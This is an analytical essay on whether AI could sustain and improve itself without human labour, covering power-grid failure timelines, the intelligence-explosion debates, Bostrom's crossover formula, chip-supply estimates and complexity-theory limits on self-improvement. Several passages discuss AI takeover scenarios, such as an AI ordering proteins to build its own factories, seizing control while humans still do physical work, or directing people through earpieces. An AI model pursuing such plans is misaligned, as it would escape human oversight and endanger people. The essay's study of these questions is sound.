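# Whether AI Can Be Built and Improved Without the Human Economy

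## What would it mean for AI not to need the human economy?

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system so far is a product of the human economy. People wrote most of the text that today's language models learned from and did most of the research behind those models. People also mine the ores and run the chip factories and power stations. Since the 1950s, some researchers have argued that AI could take over the work of improving itself, with each system designing a better one, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Whether this process could run without the more than eight billion people now alive depends on what AI would need from them.

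### If every human died tomorrow

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a test in *Self-sufficient AI*. If every human suddenly died, could the remaining AI systems keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? Today's systems could not, and most would stop running within days.

Electricity would fail first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una estimated how long the power would last in the United States and Canada without people to run it. The premise is a joke, but Una is an engineer who has spent months in power-plant control rooms. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and Una expected many to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants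 for days or weeks.

But these plants share a grid, and a few failures can bring down the rest. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants dropped out within a few hours, even though operators were working to stop it. Engineers in some 300 control centres monitor the American grid, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout--Five Years Later* (2021). Una guessed that with nobody in those rooms, most of both countries would lose power within 24 hours. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote, but gas, wind and solar power have since replaced much of it, so the timings are only a rough guide. A few places might keep power much longer. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) suggested that a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run untended for days, weeks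 or possibly years.

Data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, would keep running for about two days after the grid failed. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes that most operators keep diesel generators for power cuts. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says they usually store enough fuel for about 48 hours and calculates that a site drawing 500 megawatts would burn roughly 36,400 gallons an hour. The company sells gas generators and has a reason to make diesel look bad, but its 48-hour estimate is consistent with the one or two days that National Geographic gives for unattended generators.

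Cooling can fail even while the power is on. On 27 November 2025, the cooling system broke down at a data-centre complex in Aurora, Illinois, and the futures exchange CME had to halt trading for more than ten hours (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The owner said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Engineers and contractors on site restarted several chillers and set up temporary cooling, according to Techzine's *Cooling failure at data center temporarily halts stock trading*. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, cite a survey that linked over 70% of data-centre outages to human error. A data centre without people would have fewer outages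 of that kind, but nobody would be there to fix the ones with other causes.

That leaves the few machines with their own solar or hydroelectric power. They would run until an essential part such as a pump or power supply wore out, with no technician to fit a spare and no factory to make a new one. A nuclear plant that somehow stayed stable would need new fuel within 18 to 24 months, a job that Mulhall and colleagues say takes hundreds of specialised workers. Chip production would have stopped on the first day, when the factories lost their staff and then their power, and the number of working chips in the world could only fall from then on. The effects of that loss would be felt last, because a chip doesn't need replacing while it still works.

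### The last invention and the next machine

The classic argument that machines could take over their own improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that machines would then take over the problems of science and technology, and that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work".

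*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its famous form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

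This argument is about designing better computers, but someone still has to mine the materials, make the chips and wire the building. Good warned that he had no blueprint to offer, and he mentioned the supply of hardware only in passing. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He did not say who would make the equipment, but presumably people would. If so, the 1965 claim about invention could be true even if the 1959 claim about work was false, because people might never need to invent anything again but still have to work in factories.

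Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offered a way around the difficulty. He recast Good's thesis as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. Some of those gains need no new chip factories, because an AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing computers. In his fastest scenario, the AI exhausts these gains first, and by then it is clever enough to design proteins, order them by email from commercial laboratories and use them to build its own molecular factories.

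On this view, AI would depend on human industry, but only for a short time. The scenario still starts with computers that people built and laboratories that people staff, and its last step requires a technology that nobody has yet made work. Cotra also expects software improvements to come first, such as AI systems compressing themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects these savings to run out eventually, after which an AI population could grow only by building more hardware.

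### What people supply

AI depends on people for three things: the knowledge they have recorded, the research that leads to better systems, and the physical production of chips, buildings and power. An AI could stop needing people for one of these long before the others.

Part of the knowledge AI gets from people would outlast them. The stock is what people have already written down or measured, such as textbooks, program code, and scientific data. A model could still learn from it after they died, as long as the disks kept working. The flow is what living people keep adding, and it would end when they died. It includes the results of new experiments, an expert's verdict on a model's answer, and an engineer's memory of how a certain machine malfunctioned.

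Some of the flow is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee considered what would happen if everyone employed in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

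Cotra had two answers. Companies would already have trained AI to do that work, because automating it would be profitable, and so would have turned the flow into stock. Alternatively, AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, which would give it a flow of its own. Both answers depend on systems that do not exist yet. Lee's estimate of decades is also a guess, since nobody has tested what happens when an industry loses all its workers.

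Research and production can rely less on past work. An existing chip design can be used without its designer, but someone has to create the next one, and a power station needs attention every day.

### Able, deployed, dispensable

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording is loose enough that by January 2026 people were disputing whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met it. A stricter definition is more useful here. AGI is AI that can do the work people can do, including physical work such as plumbing, at a competitive cost. Cognitive AGI is AI that can do the part of this work that people do at a computer.

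Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. She proposed this milestone partly because it is concrete enough to bring disagreements into the open (she thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years). It also bears on the fear that AI might exterminate humanity, since an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. Cotra grants that AI could seize control while still relying on people for physical work, so the danger may arrive well before AI is self-sufficient.

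The definition requires more copies, but they need not be smarter than the originals. Cotra left out recursive self-improvement to keep the threshold minimal. Still, the copies could not multiply for long without new ideas, because they would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

AGI is a matter of ability, while self-sufficiency also depends on what people have built and installed. Whether human labour is still worth buying is a separate question. Suppose AI could direct robots through every task at a power station, but the owners have bought no robots and employ a human crew. The AI has the ability to run the station, but the station would stop if the crew died. If the owners buy the robots and the robots do all the work, the station no longer needs the crew to keep running. The owners might still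 keep the crew if robots are scarce and an extra technician speeds up repairs enough to cover the wage. Human labour stops being worth buying only when an additional worker adds less than that worker costs.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named three thresholds in this progression. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is past supremacy, because a human partner makes the computer play worse. Farming has not reached adequacy. Removing its machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them by 100%, since nobody would operate the tractors. Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, and AI could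 pass all of them in research while chip factories still depended on their workers.

AI can also depend on people to different degrees. It may need human experts who know things it does not, it may need people only for physical labor, or it may need nobody. Cotra and Lee discussed a society of the second kind, in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. These people contribute no knowledge, so any able-bodied adult could do the work. Lee thought such a society could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

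Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people AI would still need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought the number would be far larger, because the jobs left for people are scattered across the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the remaining 1%. The number matters politically because an AI that relied on tens of millions of workers, which is Cotra's guess for today, would be vulnerable if they refused to work, while one that needed a few hundred could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

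### How easily machines can replace people

Farming shows that two inputs can each be close to indispensable. Economists measure how far one can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If human work becomes 1% dearer relative to machine work, a firm that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of machine work to human work by about σ percent. The standard formula for output from two inputs is

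Y = (aX^ρ + bZ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a + b = 1 and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is output, X is machine work, Z is human work, and a and b are the weights on the two kinds of work. In this example, both weights are one half, and we start with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output. Machine work then rises to 100 units, and after that human work falls to zero.

| Machine work (X) | Human work (Z) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
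|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machine work almost doubles output, and no increase could more than double it, because the scarcer input sets the limit. With σ at 2, the same increase raises output thirtyfold, and output can go on growing. At exactly 1, the formula becomes X^a × Z^b, and output still falls to zero without people. Adequacy in Cotra's sense therefore requires σ above 1. σ can also change as robots learn new tasks, so a figure from today's factories may be a poor guide to later ones.

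The right-hand column also shows how people can be dispensable and still worth hiring. With 100 units of machine work, removing people reduces output by only about 17%. Yet one unit of human work adds 5.25 to output, seven times the 0.75 it adds alongside one unit of machine work. Supremacy cannot occur in this formula because extra human work never reduces output. It could occur only if the formula also accounted for the resources people use, such as food, and the trouble of working with them.

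## Must a machine outdo one person or all of humanity to build a better machine?

Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to outdo any individual person, but no individual has ever made a modern computer. Different people design the chips, refine the silicon and write the operating system, and all of them depend on miners, lorry drivers and power-station crews. Several critics have concluded that Good's standard was too low for building a better machine.

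### The collective argument

The objection has four steps:

1. No single person could build a modern computer.
2. Computers come from the whole economy, including the work of people who died long ago.
3. A machine as able as one person could do only what one person can do.
4. Such a machine therefore could not build its own successor. It would first have to match the combined ability of humanity, or about ten billion people in round numbers.

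If this is right, the first human-level machine would change very little. The LessWrong forum thread *AGI won't be a big deal* summarizes the argument in the rest of its title: "we already have 6 billion general intelligences on Earth".

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, made the best-known case that building a better machine takes a whole civilisation in an essay of 27 November 2017, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world today. Chollet inferred that the limits of human brains had never held AI design back, and wrote that "it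 is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". In his view, such an AI could not produce a greater one by itself, just as no person could. It would become one more contributor to civilisation, which would keep improving at the roughly linear pace he saw in science.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people already build each new tool with the best existing ones, and that computers already do calculations for chip designers that no person could do. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel has been improving itself for decades by designing its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, yet its growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding adds that Intel is a tiny part of the economy it depends on. If a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on software, he argues, hardware production and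 energy would soon limit their progress. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He grants that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends make him doubt that it will do so again.

Intel is a weaker precedent than it looks. Faster computers took over part of the designers' work, but the company still needed hundreds of people for each chip, and those people did not get faster. Its history doesn't show what would happen if the designers were software.

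Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on text compression, estimated in a post to an AGI mailing list that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or $100,000 for each of ten billion people. He explained that this would pay for several billion human-level intelligences rather than one. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) says most of the money would go on collecting about a gigabit of knowledge from each person, as fast as people can speak or type. He also rejects the idea of a last invention, because "intelligence is not a point on a line". Computers passed people long ago on some tests and still trail on others, so there is no single moment at which a machine overtakes us and continues without us.

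Mahoney had already raised doubts about self-improvement in June 2008. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked readers of the SL4 mailing list for a simulation in which agents made themselves more intelligent with no outside test to guide them. Part of his case was a theorem about program complexity, which would apply however many people or machines were involved. But his request also bears on the collective argument, because an economy gives its inventors an outside test. Customers and rival firms find out whether a new chip is better, so its designers don't have to be clever enough to know in advance.

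### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He accepted for the sake of argument that human brains can build an AI only in a large group, over a long time and with many external tools, but he saw no reason for a machine to need the same. Natural selection did not shape people for programming, and a machine could have a larger brain, run faster, specialise in code and connect directly to its own tools.

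Yudkowsky also looked for the general rule behind Chollet's conclusion, which would have to be something like the claim that no single agent can get much further on a problem civilisation has already put great effort into. Chess and Go are counterexamples, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in three days. Yudkowsky asked why AI design would be different from these games. One possible answer is that a board game fits entirely inside a computer. The machine can play millions of games without waiting for parts, whereas a new chip has to be manufactured before anyone knows how well it works.

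In his other chess example, Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine badly because speech connects them so slowly. If so, a machine could outdo a thousand people without a thousand times one person's processing power. But a chess team makes one move at a time, and most of its members duplicate one another's thinking. The match is therefore good evidence that headcount overstates a group's ability to make a single hard decision, but poor evidence about supply chains, in which people do different jobs at the same time, such as mining copper and designing chips.

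To test Chollet's claim about brains, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who could think a thousand times as fast but could not run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that this might speed up AI progress 50-fold, whereas making only the computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up fivefold at most.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, helps to check these guesses. If a share f of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes 1,000 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

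1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000).

A 50-fold gain requires f to be about 1.9%, so thinking would have to fill 98% of research time. A fivefold gain from faster computers implies that computing fills about 80%. Those shares cannot both be right if researchers always need the same mix of thinking and computing, but they can be if fast thinkers can make do with smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky assumed. Chollet's claim looks too strong even if the true gain is only threefold, but the size of the gain depends on how far thought can replace experiments.

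Yudkowsky also rejected Chollet's linear trend, pointing out that world output has grown exponentially. That growth contradicts Chollet's view that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly, but it is awkward for Yudkowsky too, because the number of people and machines grew along with output, as one would expect if the collective argument were right.

### One team against the world

The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on the same issue nine years earlier, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that he expected the economy to change more dramatically than it had after farming and industry, and that human-level machine intelligence could bring this about. But he doubted that one machine or one small team would get there far ahead of everybody else.

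Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and then enter and dominate most industries once its costs are low enough. Hanson agreed that tools improve one another in cycles and that a short, strong cycle can produce a burst of progress, but such bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

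The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the group led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and his team set out to use its own tools to make better ones. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson did not attribute this to a missing insight, and doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much. Useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as insight, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

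Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals. The gap is wider when early wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few design choices. It is narrower when rivals can copy one another, share technical standards or buy parts from one another, because a firm that buys parts shares its gains with its suppliers. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every competitor, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. In a later post, "Dreams of Autarky", he argued that people who imagine the future tend to expect far more local self-sufficiency than specialisation and trade allow.

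Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, most importantly recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this explained much of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse makes a designer's work easier but doesn't improve the designer's brain, while an AI that improves its own design methods also gets better at improving them. He expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to run away, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

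Neither man had much evidence. Engelbart's group was a single case, and it ran out of money, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that does the thinking itself. Hanson's three bursts of growth are also a small sample. But his explanation for Engelbart's failure is useful because it identifies what a lone AI project would lack, namely thousands of small insights from a large community. Whether the AI could supply them depends on how much work it can do compared with everyone outside the project.

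### Crossover

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, offered a way to make that comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His formula is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom divided the effort by who makes it:

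O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world).

The three terms are the AI's work on itself, the work of the team building it, and everyone else's contribution, such as firms designing better chips. Crossover occurs when the first term exceeds the sum of the other two.

A simple version shows what happens there. Let I be the system's intelligence, and suppose that outsiders contribute a constant effort c while the system contributes sI, an amount proportional to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance R,

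dI/dt = (c + sI)/R,

and crossover occurs at I = c/s. Well below that level, the system's own work hardly matters and intelligence rises in nearly a straight line. Well above it, growth is close to exponential. But suppose that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and R = kI. The growth rate then settles towards s/k, a constant, and progress is linear again even though the machine does nearly all the work. Both Yudkowsky's explosion and Chollet's straight line are therefore possible after crossover.

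The formula also compares the system with however many people are improving it, so there is no need to choose between one person and ten billion as the standard. If 50,000 people are improving a system, crossover comes when the system does as much useful design work as they do. Bostrom used a separate term, the civilisation baseline, for the point at which a system matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity. A system could reach crossover long before that if few people were working on it.

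People would still be needed after the crossover. Bostrom adds the three kinds of effort together, which assumes that an hour of an engineer's work can always replace an hour of the machine's. On that assumption, losing every human designer at the moment of crossover would halve the rate of improvement. If the two kinds of work are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, losing them could stop improvement altogether. The sum also leaves out the labour of making chips and running power stations, because it counts only design effort.

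### How many workers could the chips run?

When a person learns to design chips, the world gains one chip designer, but a program that learns to do so can run on every suitable computer at once. A machine "as able as one person" could therefore be a workforce of millions. This is the main flaw in the collective argument, and how serious it is depends on how many chips there are and how much computing each copy of the program needs.

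Rohit Krishnan, in *Within a decade, it's conceivable that 60-80% of all jobs could be lost*, roughly estimated the supply of AI chips. A leading chip factory can start about 30,000 silicon wafers a month, and each wafer yields perhaps 60 working chips the size of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor launched in 2022, for a total of about 21 million chips a year. Nvidia had been aiming for only 1.5 to 2 million, and Krishnan noted that memory and network equipment might be as hard to get as the processors.

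Estimates of the hardware needed to match one human worker vary widely. Mahoney assumed that language takes up a tenth of the brain and estimated that this part would need 10^13 bits of memory and 10^14 operations per character. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the memory alone would require 16 of them. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, a hundredth of Mahoney's figure, and that one retail gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed.

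A third approach is to count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) treats the token as a physical quantity that takes energy to produce, and compares world supply with demand. Tokens can also be roughly converted into workers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 30% of that speed it would produce 1,500 tokens a second. If each worker thinks at ten tokens a second, about three times the speed of speech, that is enough for 150 workers.

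The table applies these assumptions to 21 million chips. The last column adjusts for working hours, since software can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40.

| Basis of the estimate | Chips per worker | Workers running at once | Full-time human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney's memory figure | 16 | 1.3 million | 5.5 million |
| Byrnes's single graphics card | 1 | 21 million | 88 million |
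| Ten tokens a second | 1/150 | 3.2 billion | 13 billion |

The highest figure is about 2,400 times the lowest, and neither is a forecast. The lowest is probably too pessimistic, because copies of one model running together can share most of their memory. The highest assumes that ten tokens a second from such a model are equivalent to one person working, which would be true only if the model were as capable as the person. Newer chips are faster than the H100 and would raise the figure in every row, but 21 million H100s would draw about 15 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

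At one chip per worker, matching ten billion full-time employees would take about 2.4 billion chips, or 113 years of that factory's output. If the number of chips in use doubled every year, reaching that total would take about seven years from 21 million chips, or about ten years from 2 million. Even the ten-billion threshold could therefore be reached fairly soon if chip production could keep doubling, but this calculation doesn't show whether it could do so without a great deal of human labour.

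### How much of humanity's work goes into a computer?

Ten billion is also the wrong target, because most people's work has little to do with computers. Cotra guessed that AI today relies on tens of millions of workers. Thirty million would be 0.3% of ten billion. In the table, the estimate based on one graphics card gives nearly three times that many workers, and Mahoney's gives about a fifth as many. However, many of the workers AI relies on do manual jobs, such as mining, that software cannot do without robots.

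Those 30 million workers rely on everyone else, as a defender of the larger number could point out. Farmers feed them, teachers trained them and nurses look after them. The workers need these services because they are human. A machine workforce would need electricity, buildings and spare parts, which a much smaller economy might provide.

A better defence is that the rest of the economy pays for computers and tries them out. Chip factories are so expensive that they need a vast number of customers, and billions of people buy phones and laptops. For years, most of the demand for graphics chips came from people playing video games, and researchers later found that the same chips were good for training neural networks. Nobody in 1999 would have counted gamers as essential to AI. An AI economy might make up for the lost sales by buying chips for itself, but such unplanned discoveries would be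 harder to replace.

Whoever builds a better machine can also use the factories, textbooks and programs that already exist, and needs to add only the next improvement. The collective argument is framed as if everything had to be built from scratch. Sometimes very few people can make the next improvement. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They relied on other people's chips and decades of published ideas, but they didn't have to repeat that work, and neither would a machine in their position.

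### Can copies of one mind replace a population of specialists?

*artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* argues against expecting much from artificial brains, because adding brains has sharply diminishing returns. Its example is that few people would say a world of 70 billion would be much better off than one of 7 billion. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of those extra people would not be researchers and all of them would need food and schooling, while a company could copy whichever system was best at the job it wanted done. But the worry about diminishing returns is reasonable, and it is more serious for copies than for people, because copies of one program might not differ from one another as people do.

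Suppose that N judges estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance v, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

v × (r + (1 − r)/N).

As N grows, this approaches rv, so even an unlimited number of judges is only as reliable as 1/r independent ones. If copies of one model have errors with a correlation of 0.5, a billion of them are as reliable as two independent judges. At a correlation of 0.01, they are as reliable as a hundred. Human experts' errors are not independent either, because they share training and fashions, but copies with the same memories would probably have more blind spots in common. Giving the copies different instructions and data, and adding some randomness, would reduce the problem.

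The formula applies to many minds working on one question. When the work consists of many separate jobs, two copies with the same blind spots can still do twice as much as one, provided they have the right skills. Machines may have an advantage in acquiring those skills. As Yudkowsky pointed out in the MIRI essay, every newborn person has to learn from scratch, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. A company would have to train an AI specialist only once before making a million copies. The amount of training needed would then depend on the number of different specialities, which is much smaller than the number of people.

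Nobody knows how much smaller. The US government's O*NET database lists about a thousand occupations, but two technicians with the same job title may know the quirks of different machines. If each of ten billion people had Mahoney's gigabit of knowledge and none of it overlapped, the total would be 10^19 bits, or more than a billion gigabytes. Most of it must overlap, since people share languages, schoolbooks and common sense, and much of the rest (the layout of a kitchen, the names of a neighbour's children) is irrelevant to making computers. What remains includes the unwritten knowledge that Lee thought would take decades to recover if the semiconductor workforce disappeared. Copying does not produce that knowledge, but once one copy had acquired it, the others could have it too.

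The first two steps of the collective argument still hold. No single person could build a computer, and producing the ones we have took a very large economy. But the third step, which equates a human-level machine with a single human worker, fails, and the ten-billion threshold depends on it. The real threshold varies with the job. A better algorithm may take the work of a few researchers with access to enough chips, while a new generation of hardware takes something closer to the work of tens of millions of people, much of it manual.

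## Can a program write one more capable than itself without outside information?

Mahoney argued against self-improvement by citing a theorem that a program with no input cannot write another program much more complex than itself. If greater ability required greater complexity, an AI could design a better AI only with outside help, and most of that help has so far come from people. The theorem is correct, but "complexity" has a narrow technical meaning here.

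### How complex can a successor be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the strings 0101010101 and 1001011100 as examples. A program can print the first by repeating "01" five times, but the second has no such pattern. The difference in program length is small for ten digits, but it grows with longer strings. A one-line program can print a million digits of the repeating pattern, while the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. A program is also a string, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

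Suppose that a program P₁ takes no input and prints a program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can recover Pₙ by running P₁, then running whatever it prints, and stopping when Pₙ appears. The instructions for doing this have a fixed length c, whatever n is. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + (bits needed to write n) + c.

Writing the generation number n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. For a million generations, that is fewer than 30 bits. For the sequence to gain a kilobyte of complexity, the number of generations would have to be more than 2,000 digits long.

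The bound fails if the programs can take in outside information. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the bound in reverse to show that no fixed program can reproduce the history of a system that keeps acquiring new distinctions too irregular to compress. A program sealed off from outside information could not be such a system, because everything it did could be reproduced from P₁ and n.

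### Mahoney's sealed program

Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list for a model of self-improvement in which nobody tells the agents how to improve. He ruled out genetic algorithms because they make random changes and use an outside test to select the best ones. In a later message, he explained that only the parent may judge its offspring.

One candidate he considered was an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser dying. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. But an altered copy might cheat, perhaps by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and progress would end once the agents had solved chess. He then considered problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring ever larger numbers. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and he argued that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence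 as solving them. That seems too strong, because a program can multiply two large primes almost instantly, while an ordinary computer needs far longer to recover them from the product by any known method.

In September 2008 Mahoney posted a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial", with a draft paper. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the draft's definitions. A goal is a function that scores a program's output. One program improves on another if it eventually scores higher in the same running time. A program is self-improving if it prints a successor that improves on it, the successor prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

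In a toy example that satisfies this definition, the goal is to print a large number. Program k prints k × t when it has t steps to run, and on a special input it prints a copy of itself with k raised by one. For the same t, each program prints a larger number than the one before it, but it is no more intelligent.

In the discussion of Mahoney's question, Peter de Blanc had already used numbered copies for another purpose, to argue against the unqualified claim that no machine can output a machine more complex than itself. His machine copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Each copy does the same, which produces an endless series of different machines. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some copy must be more complex. The machine that built the first such copy was no more complex than the original, so it built a machine more complex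 than itself.

This counterexample fits the bound. The original and the number N together specify copy N, so the copy can be only about log₂ N bits more complex than the original, and those bits just encode its serial number. Thomas McCabe replied that de Blanc was right but that the theorem hardly mattered for AI. He noted that the complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but that their usefulness could differ by more.

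In *A model of RSI*, another list member, Denis (2008), objected that a computer has no real boundary between program and data, so a program gains nothing special by rewriting itself. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not separate self-improvement from an ordinary program that gets better results when it runs for longer. He proposed instead that only improvement without outside information should count as self-improvement, which would exclude machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development.

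Most people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, everyone agrees that it involves models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models, but people disagree about how strong the feedback must be. An AI that improved its successors by running experiments would qualify, and Mahoney's theorem would not apply to it.

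### A page of rules

Even for a sealed program, the bound is a poor guide to ability. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by following every possible game to its end and working backwards. A beginner at Go could write this program, and it would play perfectly if it had enough time. But Go has more than 10^170 legal positions, so no real computer could finish the search.

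Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a simple learning procedure. Such a program has almost the same complexity after one game as after 10^20 games, because the source code, the starting settings and the number of games are enough to recreate either version. But only the experienced version can beat a strong player without further training. Denis had made a similar point on the SL4 list, where he defined self-improvement as finding ways to solve problems with less time and memory.

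A program can even become more capable as its complexity falls. The equation for a thrown ball's path takes less space than a table of a hundred measured positions, and it predicts more accurately where the ball will go.

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives an extreme example, a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory, simulates a whole universe in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads across the galaxies. The civilisation's complexity would be only 400 bits, but it could solve problems far beyond any human. By contrast, adding random bits to a program raises its complexity without making it more capable. Yudkowsky also dismissed the idea that a system must be as clever as whatever it builds, comparing it to inferring that Einstein's mother was a great physicist.

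A program's complexity limits how well it can solve one kind of problem. No program can correctly predict, for all programs up to a size much larger than its own, which will eventually stop. Some people concluded that an AI must take in complexity from outside to become better at mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that this does not follow, because real programs come nowhere near the limit and raising it would not make them any better.

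His imaginary civilisation needs computing power that no real AI will have. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure for observers with limited computing power, called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure such an observer can learn from data. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine which cells on a grid live or die, and the live cells form recognisable objects that move about. A limited computer can predict more by learning how these objects behave, which an unlimited one would not need to do because it could simulate every cell. The limited computer can generate the data it learns from by running the rules. By this measure, computation creates information that a machine can use.

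### Von Neumann's threshold

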